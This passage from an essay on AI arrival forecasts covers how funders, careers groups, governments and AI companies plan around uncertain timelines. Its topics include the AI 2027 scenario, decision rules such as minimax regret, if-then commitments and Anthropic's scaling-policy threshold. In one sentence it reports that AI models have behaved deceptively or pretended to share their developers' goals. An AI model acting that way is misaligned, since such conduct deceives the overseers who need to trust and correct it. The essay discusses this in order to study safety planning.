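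The increase was still undecided at the start of the year. In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because creating new organisations takes a lot of staff time. If he had to choose, he preferred to prepare for larger growth in 2027 and 2028. Berger admitted that the people who expected AGI soon had predicted events much better than he had. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, but now expected fast progress to continue by default.

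As well as changing how much it gives, the funder has sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after his first conversation with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got approval for an initial $10 million to set up an institute where mathematicians would work on AI safety. Quick decisions help most if AI is close. Saving three months gives a grantee 5% more time if AI is five years away, but only about 1% more if it is 20 years away. Faster approval also means less scrutiny of each grant, and it is too early to know how much that will matter.

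Coefficient Giving also launched a team in 2025, under Claire Zabel, to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams specialise by subject and plan for a range of arrival dates. The funder can therefore prepare for early arrival without requiring every grantmaker to focus on it. If forecasts change again, it can expand or shrink one team and leave the others alone.

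Besides earlier arrival, it gave a second reason for growing. It expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money well. That preparation takes time, however much the donors give. The two reasons can favour different grants. If AI arrives in 2028, the best grants pay for useful work immediately. Preparing an organisation to use $50 million in 2029 makes sense only if there will still be time to spend it.

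The funder's giving in other areas confirms that AI timelines don't fully explain the growth in its grants. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to over $150 million so far in 2026, nearly as steep an increase as in AI. Some of that may reflect fear of AI-assisted weapons, but the funder is also significantly expanding its work on global health and farm animals. Its largest backer, Good Ventures, was eager to give faster. Berger's letter adds a cause related more to current AI than to future AI. It says that better models made AI safety experiments more productive in early 2025, so money and talent became the main limits on technical research. Grants for that research more than tripled in a year, from $46 million to $157 million.

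Nobody outside the organisation can say how much of the $1 billion each cause accounts for. Some of the causes are also connected. Much of the expected new philanthropy would come from fortunes made in AI, so a long stall in AI progress would both weaken the case for acting quickly and reduce those donations.

Coefficient Giving says it will keep growing as long as it finds opportunities worth backing, and it names no forecast that would make it slow down. Staff time is still its main constraint, as it was in 2022. It also has fewer forecasters of its own since Cotra and two colleagues who worked on large questions of AI strategy left in 2025. Berger wants to hire researchers who can use outside work of that kind to decide on grants.

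### How uncertainty entered the four decisions

| Decision | Forecast | What moved | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | At least 10% by 2036 | Senior staff time | Specified evidence, with a review after about a year |
| MIRI, 2024 | AI arrives before the research is ready | Priority, from research to policy and communication | More time, or an easier problem |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | AGI plausible by 2030, later "within the next decade" | Nearly all new content and research | Signs it has yet to name |
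| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Possibly within a few years | Over $1 billion in grants | A shortage of good projects |

Karnofsky made the most explicit forecast to justify the smallest commitment, a year of senior staff's attention. He gave a probability, said how robust it was and listed what would have changed it. Ten years later, the same organisation is committing over $1 billion a year based on a forecast of "potentially within the next few years".

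This vagueness can be defended when the decision is whether to work on AI at all. A 10% chance was close to the point where AI might not have deserved priority, so the exact figure mattered. Once the chance is several times higher, nobody needs a precise figure to make that decision. But a funder still needs one to decide how fast to spend and how much to put into projects that mature after 2030. Vagueness is therefore a bigger weakness for Coefficient Giving than for 80,000 Hours, which was mainly choosing what to work on.

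Coefficient Giving hedges internally, with one team for early arrival and others that cover a range of dates. 80,000 Hours instead specialises and leaves other causes to groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. A staff member said it had published its plans partly so that others could adjust. Specialising can work for a careers service if other groups fill the gap. The largest funder in a field can't rely on others in this way, because no one else has enough money to cover the dates it neglects.

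Twice, a forecast moved by years without changing an organisation's plans. Cotra's median came ten years closer in 2022, but Open Philanthropy's grants were still limited by staff. 80,000 Hours shifted its emphasis to after 2030 but kept the same strategy because AGI was still close enough to justify it. Before trying to influence such an organisation with a new forecast, it would help to know what keeps its plans from changing. At Open Philanthropy in 2022, hiring another good grantmaker would probably have moved more money than bringing the median another five years closer.

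## What goes wrong when one date is treated as settled?

A forecaster can assign probability to a wide range of arrival dates and still become known for a single year. People who plan around that year can lose credibility or funding, or adopt policies that suit only one future.

### *AI 2027* and the year in its title

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people within about a year. In the ending they considered more likely, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

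The AI 2027 team was not confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median at publication as 2028 and Eli Lifland's as 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

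*AI 2027* kept its date for two reasons. The year had been Kokotajlo's median when work on the first draft began in January 2024, and it was still his most likely single year at publication. Lifland also said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with Daniel Filan, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

A story made of likely events also tends to have AI arriving earlier than the median date. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every month, but there is a 60% chance that it happens at least once in 30 months. Some surprises could speed AI up, but a war or a strict law could delay it by years.

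The authors' medians for AGI have moved a good deal since the first draft.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

(The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half the group reported that month.) The two men's forecasts were 11 years apart when the project started, so a title taken from one forecast could not represent both.

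Many journalists treated 2027 as a prediction. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) counted down to "that prophesied AGI moment", although it also said that the team had called AGI by 2027 plausible. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the year it previously considered most likely with its new median. Some had also attributed the default forecast on its website to Kokotajlo when it was Lifland's.

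The team was partly to blame. It admits that it did not report its old medians very prominently. In late November 2025, more than seven months after publication, it added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

Events have since moved back towards the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as it did five months later in the scenario. This helped bring their forecasts for automated AI research back to 2027.

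### Was it a mistake to name an early year?

The argument for naming a specific date is that people need to hear about a serious danger before it becomes the most likely outcome. If there is a one-in-five chance of disaster within three years, a warning based on the median forecast could come too late to act on. Lifland told AXRP that the title of AI 2027 made people focus on timelines more than the team had expected, but that many of them rightly came to believe AI could arrive quickly. He also thinks people who enter AI safety through the scenario understand the threat better than those who enter in other ways.

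Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, expects that if 2027 passes without incident, many people will dismiss the forecasters and the wider community around them. He thinks most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, even if academics may hope they take it as a median. The AI 2027 team could have reduced this risk by setting its story in 2029 or 2030, between its two main medians, which would still have seemed alarmingly close to most readers.

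There is good evidence that the scenario reached people, but much less that it changed what they did. Lifland is judging his own work. The team says its biggest predictive error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, and the survey it used to track that attention showed no increase. There is even less evidence of lasting damage. The headlines of January 2026 show how the press may treat a missed date, but nobody can measure the effect of a quiet 2027 yet, and the team's latest forecasts suggest the year may not be quiet.

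A forecaster who gave honest probabilities should lose little credibility when a year passes without AI arriving. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival by January 2029 at 28%. Suppose a sceptic put it at 5%, and an official trusts the two equally. If AI has not arrived by January 2029, the official's confidence that Kokotajlo had the better forecast should fall from 50% to 43%. If Kokotajlo had said 95%, it should fall to 5%.

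Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a riskier forecast than *AI 2027* did. In early 2025 he said that AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. If it doesn't, he can't explain that he meant a most likely year. *AI 2027* can be defended that way, but few of the people who know its title will read the explanation. The scenario was worth publishing, and a title without a year would have kept most of its benefits.

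### When AI missed its dates before

AI researchers have lost funding before because they fell short of expectations. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. Respected scientists wrote to him that machines might have all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of the field had yet achieved the major impact its researchers had promised. Programs that worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively.

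The council then cut its support, and substantial AI research survived at only a few British universities. Missed promises were only part of Lighthill's case. He divided the field into industrial automation, computer models of the brain, and work on robots meant to connect the two. He respected the first two but thought the third had achieved little and had failed to connect them. The episode is therefore good evidence that inflated promises can make a field vulnerable, but not that a missed date is enough to make it collapse.

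Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 with a ten-year plan. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. The engineers aimed to build machines that could perform up to a billion logical inferences a second, using many processors at once and programming languages based on formal logic.

By 1992 the government had spent more than $400 million. The engineers had built working parallel computers and a large body of software, which the ministry offered free to anyone. Few companies wanted it, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap and most of the industry had no use for specialised logic machines. The project had committed to one kind of technology as well as one schedule, and the commitment to the technology did more damage.

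Other governments had taken the Japanese schedule seriously. In 1983, a decade after the Lighthill cuts, Britain responded with the Alvey programme, a five-year, £350 million computing effort that included AI. Japan's ambitious date therefore helped restore AI funding that Britain had cut partly because of earlier promises. In Japan, public funding continued despite the failure, and the ministry started another ten-year computing programme in 1992.

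Both cases involve people who promised to build AI, whereas *AI 2027* warned about it. That difference matters when using this history to predict what would happen if AGI didn't arrive in 2027. Funding also differs. In 1973, British AI researchers depended on a public sponsor and had almost no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic now have about $100 billion a year in revenue between them, and their customers would keep paying for useful products even if AGI were ten years late.

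AI safety is in a position more like that of British AI in 1973. Safety researchers have little to sell, and a few donors and governments pay for most of their work. One sceptical review at a large funder could lead to cuts in their funding, as Lighthill's did for the robotics groups. If the forecast date passes without the predicted AI, safety research could therefore lose its funding while AI development remains well funded.

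### When everyone makes the same bet

A community that loses credibility when advanced AI doesn't arrive in the predicted year will find it harder to recover if it has also abandoned its slower projects. Any one person may be right to drop a project that needs five years or more. But if everyone does, and advanced AI then arrives late, there will be no senior officials who understand AI, no mature alternative to today's safety methods and no institution ready to enforce a treaty.

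The loss can be large even if late arrival is unlikely. Suppose 100 people all do quick projects, and the value of each kind of work is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of people doing it. Moving 10 of them to slow projects lowers the value of the quick work by only 0.10 units, because the other 90 still produce most of it. If the slow work is ready in time, its value rises from zero to 2.40 units. The move is therefore worthwhile if the slow work has more than about a 4% chance of being ready in time. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, even a project that takes until January 2037 had a 24% chance of being ready in time.

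This example assumes that both kinds of work are equally important and that people can switch easily between them. A slow project could be worth much less, or the 10 people could be unusually good at quick work. But the community should leave the slow work unstaffed only if it is less than a fifth as valuable as the quick work.

Ord says in his interview with Wiblin that building a European or international alternative to an American national project would be pointless if AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing anyone does if it is ten years away. A government that treats the two-year forecast as settled will never start building one, even if AI turns out to be ten years away.

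Bets also become correlated when people rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason for their November update. Many other people changed their views after reading the same report, and some after reading what Lifland's team wrote about it. If METR overestimated the speed-up, they all moved in the wrong direction. A funder who hears "2027" from six people should find out how many of them have a separate reason for it.

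The danger of abandoning slow work is clear from the arithmetic, but it is uncertain whether the AI safety community has done so, because the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Ord sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but appeals are a poor measure of what people do, since someone ten years into a government career has little reason to write a post about it.

### Export controls and the year 2035

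Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Ord argues in Forethought that the controls may well have backfired by 2035. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and by then it will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. He writes that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

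The public record supports only part of this. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and needed as large a lead as possible. The Commerce Department justified the October rule mainly by China's use of advanced computing for weapons and surveillance. Neither gave a date for advanced AI. Officials may have discussed one in private, but the controls also make sense on military grounds alone, without any view on AGI.

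Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build a chip industry anyway. It set up a national fund for the purpose in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. The controls also cover chipmaking machines, which slows the industry that the chip restrictions encourage. This is a good reply to the claim that the controls gave Beijing its ambition, but it is less convincing about Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips. They now have to buy from domestic chipmakers, who gain orders and experience they used to lack.

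Nobody can yet say which effect will be larger in 2035, and how much that matters depends on when transformative AI is forecast to arrive. Ord's median is 2038, so most of his probability falls after the date by which he fears the policy will have backfired. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues put a large part of the probability before 2028, long before 13 years of Chinese investment could pay off. Two officials who agree on everything about chips could therefore still disagree about the controls because their timelines differ.

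The example shows how a policy can depend on an unstated arrival date. It isn't good evidence that the controls were a mistake, or that a belief in early arrival led to them.

### "Nobody knows" as a reason to wait

Planners can make the opposite mistake with a late median. Someone who hears "2038" may conclude that nothing needs to be done until the 2030s, although Ord's distribution also gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years. A minister who hears that experts disagree may choose the date that requires the least action.

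This minister is like the mayor of the threatened town in Ord's volcano comparison, who learns of a 20% chance of an eruption next year. The mayor reasons that experts also consider a quiet year credible, and carries on as before. The town will probably avoid an eruption in any one year. But if the chance stays at 20% a year, it has a 67% chance of at least one eruption within five years, and the same reasoning would leave it without an evacuation plan throughout.

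Waiting for the experts to agree is no better. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI is very unlikely to go away until the events are happening, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He may be too pessimistic, since METR's work at Anthropic changed several well-informed forecasts within a week. But those forecasts changed only about a year before the period the forecasters are now worried about, which leaves too little time to negotiate a treaty or train a regulator's staff.

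Governments do write plans around one assumed pace. China's "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council published in August 2025, sets a single schedule for AI adoption. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for the country to become an "intelligent society" by 2035. These steady targets are reasonable for getting factories and hospitals to use AI. But they would be little help if AI automated its own research in 2027, and they could push officials to deploy systems on schedule even if the technology wasn't ready. The policy is a set of goals, though, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials expect.

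In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They range from one in which highly capable systems are hard to control to one in which AI disappoints. Officials who use them have to consider more than one pace of progress, although all five scenarios describe the same year.

Ord thinks governments make a bigger mistake than safety specialists, which is plausible because governments control far more money and can pass laws. But he and Wiblin base their criticism on their impressions of officials, and a published strategy may leave out contingency plans that a government keeps secret.

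### How to state a forecast without giving one date

Ord suggests that "we don't know" summarizes his forecast better than any year. That summary is honest but easy to abuse, as the example of the minister shows. Most other short summaries of a forecast also lose something important. The table applies several of them to Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution.

| Statement | What listeners may miss |
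|---|---|
| "Most likely in 2028" | The chance of arrival by then is only 27% |
| "In about four years" | Arrival next year and arrival after 2050 are both credible |
| "Between 2027 and some time after 2050" | The early years are much more likely than the late ones |
| "It can't be ruled out before 2030" | The chance is substantial, not remote |
| "28% by January 2029, 35% in the next four years, 13% in the four after that, 24% later" | Little, if they can follow four numbers |

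Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean roughly three to five. This is his impression, not a survey result, but it fits what happened to *AI 2027*.

A range avoids that problem, but a very wide one can sound useless, so three percentiles are often better. Lifland told AXRP that his median for the Automated Coder was 2032, with about a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and a 75% chance by around 2040. He has since moved to earlier dates. Many Americans already read numbers like these, because universities publish the range of test scores for the middle half of their students. But a journalist with room for one number will probably take the median.

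"It can't be ruled out before 2030" is easy to say and hard to misquote, but it is true whether the chance is 2% or 40%. Adding "and it will probably happen before 2040" helps because it gives listeners an early date to prepare for and a later one to expect, but they still have to guess what "probably" means. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

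For a minister or a newspaper, the best compromise is probably a sentence that gives the chances of early and late arrival. For the same distribution, it could be: "There's about a one-in-four chance that this arrives before 2029, and about a one-in-four chance that it takes until after 2036." It has no central year to put in a headline, and someone who remembers only half of it will still know that the forecaster was unsure. 80,000 Hours came closer to this when it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade", but it left out the probabilities.

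The forecaster should also define the event and say whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down. Later updates should use the same statistic, to avoid repeating the confusion of January 2026. It also helps to explain in advance what it would mean if AI took longer to arrive. If it has not arrived by January 2029, Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution implies a 49% chance that it arrives in the next four years, up from 35%. That figure will be much easier to defend in 2029 if the forecaster publishes it now, rather than working it out after the headlines have appeared.

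## Can plans be made to depend less on dates?

A plan built on a forecast date can go wrong when the forecast changes, however carefully the date was stated. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved more than two years later and then about a year and a half earlier. People who plan for floods and climate change have a similar problem and have developed two ways to rely less on forecasts. One is to choose a plan without using probabilities. The other is to name an event in advance and act once it happens.

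### Choosing without probabilities

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), of the American research organisation RAND, argued in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* that planners should ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Under their approach, called robust decision making, a planner looks for a plan that does acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. They used sustainable development as their example.

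The planner uses a computer model to test a candidate plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then change the plan to cope with the combinations in which it fails, and test it again. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with the usual practice of using models and data to describe one best-estimate future.

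In the earlier table, the quick Option A yields 10, 6, 4 and 3 units across the four arrival periods, from earliest to latest, and the slow Option B yields 0, 2, 15 and 25. If an acceptable plan must yield at least 5 units no matter when AI arrives, both options fail. An even split of the budget passes, because with the same square-root returns as before it yields 7.1, 5.7, 13.4 and 19.8.

The next step is to look for assumptions that the even split depends on, such as A's starting date. If A starts in December 2026 instead of early 2026, the split achieves almost nothing for arrivals before January 2029. A funder who noticed this could add a project that takes effect within months. The method's main attraction is that the funder can find this problem without estimating the chance of early arrival.

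The funder still had to decide that 5 units was enough. Any split that gives A at least 31% of the budget, but not quite all of it, meets that standard. If the standard rises to 6 units, A needs at least 64%, and no split can guarantee 7. A small change in the standard can therefore matter as much as a change in the forecast.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Two older decision rules need neither probabilities nor a standard. One is maximin, under which a planner chooses the option whose worst result is best. A's worst result is 3 and B's is 0, so the planner chooses A.

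Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the shortfall between an option's result and the best that any option would have achieved in the same period. A's largest regret is 22 units, because it yields 3 when B would have yielded 25. B's largest regret is 10 units, for arrival in the current presidential term, so the planner chooses B.

The two rules disagree, so a planner needs some other reason to prefer one of them. Maximin is so cautious that it would favour A even if arrival in the current term had a one-in-a-million chance, or if B yielded 25,000 units for a late arrival. Minimax regret, by contrast, depends heavily on B's uncertain payoff from a late arrival.

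Minimax regret also has a stranger weakness: adding an option the planner rejects can change their choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes Option C, which yields 30 units in the current term and nothing later. B's largest regret rises to 30, C's is 25 and A's is still 22, so the planner switches from B to A.

Funders who can divide their money have an easier choice. The table shows the results of applying both rules to every possible split, again assuming square-root returns. The last column uses Kokotajlo's early-2026 probabilities.

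| Plan | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in A | 3 | 22 | 6.14 |
| Everything in B | 0 | 10 | 8.65 |
| 90% in A, the maximin split | 6.3 | 14 | 8.56 |
| 39% in A, the minimax-regret split | 5.3 | 3.8 | 10.59 |

The minimax-regret split is close to the one-third share that gives the highest expected value, 10.61 units. A funder who distrusts the probabilities would lose almost no expected value here by ignoring them. This is partly luck, since other payoffs or probabilities would produce a larger gap, but it is another reason to fund both kinds of work. Someone choosing between two careers can't divide their effort so easily and has to decide whether to minimize regret or maximize expected value.

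### Should anyone minimise regret?

Toby Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose a plan to minimise regret instead of maximising impact. It is one of 14 common mistakes about timelines that he discussed with Wiblin in their 2026 interview. By regret, he meant the feeling. People imagine spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, and avoid the project so that they won't feel like a "chump".

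In the example, someone afraid of wasting six years would avoid B, but minimax regret favours B because it also counts what the funder would miss by never starting. People seldom regret never starting as strongly as they regret wasted years, because they can't see the research field they failed to found.

Ord's objection still applies to the formal rule when the probabilities are lopsided. Since the November forecasts, a 60% chance of arrival in the current term is no longer far-fetched. At that probability, if the other periods kept their relative odds, A would have an expected value of 7.9 and B 4.8. A planner who minimised the largest regret would still choose B and give up nearly 40% of the expected value.

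The reply is that an expected value is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* argues that what an organisation knows about such a system can't easily be reduced to an agreed model or probability distribution, so methods that start from one are of limited use. AI timelines fit this description well, since AI researchers' median dates differ by more than half a century depending on whether a survey asks about tasks or occupations. Averaging payoffs over answers like these can give a precise figure that has little evidence to support it.

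This is a good reason to distrust the second decimal place of 8.65, but not to ignore the probabilities. The funder can use them at the end. A becomes better than B when the chance of arrival in the current term passes about 42%, so the funder only needs to judge whether it is above or below that. Someone who would never write down a full distribution may still be able to do this. In spring 2026 most forecasters would have said "below", but by December they were much less likely to agree, and splitting the budget had become the safer course.

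### Acting on a trigger

A trigger is an observable event that people agree in advance will start or change a plan. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommended building such triggers into policies. Their example from climate policy was a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost of the cuts.

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a fuller version, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and tried it on water management in the Rhine delta. Planners list the available measures and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. For example, existing flood defences might suffice until the sea has risen by half a metre. They then map which measures could take over at that point and choose signs to monitor so they can switch in time. Because they define the switch by sea level, people who expect a half-metre rise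 in 2050 and people who expect it in 2090 can support the same plan.

Holden Karnofsky proposed something similar for AI in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An AI company or regulator commits to delaying any model that has a stated capability until stated precautions are in place. His main example is a model whose advice could give a novice a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no expertise. The company would then have to reliably stop even determined users from getting such advice, and protect the model well enough that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) suggests six capabilities that might justify such commitments.

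People who disagree about when AI will gain a certain capability can still agree that a company should commit to taking precautions if it does. Those who think the capability is imminent expect the precautions to start soon, while those who think it is decades away expect the company to do little more than run tests. Karnofsky saw such a commitment as an appealing compromise between the two groups.

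He also acknowledged that tests can't fully rule out that a model has a capability, so a company should leave a buffer and act when a model seems close to it. He said commitments of this type work better for sudden disasters than for harms that build up through many small incidents, and he didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits.

People may also fail to recognise a trigger they never wrote down. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI models have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. The author chose these triggers knowing what had happened, which weakens the argument, but the post is right to warn that people get used to events they once considered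 alarming.

### When the warning is too short

A trigger removes the need for a forecast only if there is enough time to act after it. Suppose a programme takes three years and the trigger comes 18 months before AI arrives. A funder who waits for the trigger will finish 18 months too late. To finish in time, the funder must start at least 18 months before the trigger, which requires forecasting when the trigger will come.

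The funder can at least calculate how much waiting reduces the chance of being ready in time. If the trigger is equally likely to come at any time from the start of 2028 to the end of 2031, a programme that starts in January 2027 has an 88% chance of being ready before AI arrives. The chance falls to 63% if the programme starts in January 2028, and to zero if it starts only when the trigger comes.

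The length of the warning is uncertain too. Suppose a funder counts a time horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's tests as arrival, which the current trend would reach in the autumn of 2028. On that trend the horizon doubles five times in 18 months, so to get 18 months of warning the funder should set the trigger at about 63 hours. Models would reach that around April 2027, but a three-year programme should have started in the autumn of 2025 to finish by arrival. If progress became twice as fast after the trigger, the warning would shrink to nine months.

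A funder could act on an earlier sign that gives three years' warning, but early signs tend to be less reliable. If AI arrives within the expected time after only half of these signs, the funder starts two programmes for every one it needs. That is still worthwhile if a timely programme does more than twice as much good as the same money would do elsewhere.

Triggers therefore work best for actions that can be taken quickly. In Ord's volcano comparison, the town can wait for signs of an eruption before evacuating, but it has to start digging earthworks before those signs appear. The "fire alarm" in Cook and Corlouer's spending model helped only because the funder could spend money within months of hearing it.

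Companies have met the same limit. Karnofsky noted that a company might need to predict how many years away a capability is, so that it can hire enough people to have the precautions ready. Anthropic said at the time that several of its teams had greatly increased hiring for this reason.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's experience in late 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has happened. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates or greatly accelerates AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model becomes able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

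On October 26 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 9 it released a model that it did not think met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. On November 10 it amended the filing again and said the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

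The two statements are compatible, because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Acting on an expectation was also reasonable, because much of the evidence, as acknowledged in the filing, comes from lagging indicators. By the time test scores show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. A company that waits for proof will therefore apply its precautions late. To act sooner, it has to rely on a forecast, and Anthropic's trigger works only because it includes one.

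Well-informed people with unusual access, inside and outside Anthropic, had already disagreed about whether the observed acceleration had passed a factor of 2. In August Anthropic reported that it was below 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the same report and thought the company might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying in November that it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed it.

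The new determination is even harder to check. Anthropic didn't specify in its filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted METR's account of its forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publicly that sharing the details could help other companies go faster. He also promised a company report on where it stood against its policy. Withholding the details may be a sensible trade-off for Anthropic, but a funder shouldn't release money based on a signal that only one company can see. A public measurement or the judgement of a named outside group would be safer.

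It is also unclear what actions the threshold triggers. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy describes plans to record all critical AI development and to use AI to look for security threats from both people and AI systems. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026 the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors pressed ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop such policies in 2023, supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy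 v3*, he writes that one original goal was to force companies to work urgently on precautions. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that he now considers the specific commitments a mistake.

A foundation can keep a promise to release a reserve more easily than a company can keep a promise to pause, because the company may lose customers to a rival and the foundation has no such competitor. But the foundation's trustees can still change their minds, so it should publish the trigger for releasing the reserve and name the person who decides whether it has happened.

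### What a funder can do

The easiest step is to pay large grants in stages, with a review between payments. At each review, the funder can stop projects that have failed an early test and ask whether the others will still finish in time. The option to stop early makes slow research like ARC's easier to justify.

Paying a grant in stages makes it harder for the grantee to hire good people, who may not want a job with only one year of guaranteed pay. It can also slow the work. Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, a six-month gap between payments could lower by nearly 6 percentage points the chance that a project due around 2030 takes effect in time. Funders can avoid most of these problems by approving the whole sum at the start and stating what would end the payments, so that the grantee doesn't have to apply again.

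A funder can also keep some money uncommitted, in case a trigger or a new forecast reveals something urgent. This means funding less work today. If results grow with the square root of spending, holding back $20 million from a $100 million budget reduces what the budget achieves now by about 11%. Suppose the $20 million could later go to a separate, equally important problem that nobody can usefully fund yet. Then holding it back does more good in expectation if the chance of spending it in time is above about 24%. A reserve with no such use in view is much harder to justify, especially for a funder who expects AI soon.

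Slow steps should start before the trigger. Perhaps the first 18 months of the three-year programme go on finding a director, registering an organisation, negotiating access to data and drafting procedures. If the funder pays for those steps now, the remaining work fits within the 18 months of warning. Anthropic and METR did something like this when they began arranging METR's investigation earlier in 2026, expecting progress to keep accelerating. The investigation would have been much less useful if they had started negotiating access in November.

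Preparation costs money even if nobody ever needs it. Suppose it costs $3 million, plus $1 million a year to keep the organisation ready. If the trigger comes after four years, the funder will have spent $7 million before the main work begins. If it never comes, most of the money is lost. Staff may also leave while they wait, so it helps to give them useful work, such as testing current models.

Finally, a funder can set dates for reviewing its plans, perhaps every six months, and write down what would change them. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy listed the findings that would lower its estimate. Reviews take senior staff time, and frequent ones encourage the funder to follow every swing in opinion. A funder that changed course with each of Kokotajlo's published medians would have slowed down in January 2026 and sped up again in April. Cook found that shifts of less than 10 percentage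 points gain almost nothing, so a funder could agree to leave its plans alone unless its estimate has moved by more than that.

A funder with a fixed review calendar can also go months without acting on important news. One that reviewed its plans at the end of October 2026 would have missed METR's report by a week. Funders should therefore allow an extra review when a named event occurs, such as a published finding that AI has doubled the pace of research, and cap the number of extra reviews in a year so that scheduled reviews remain the norm.
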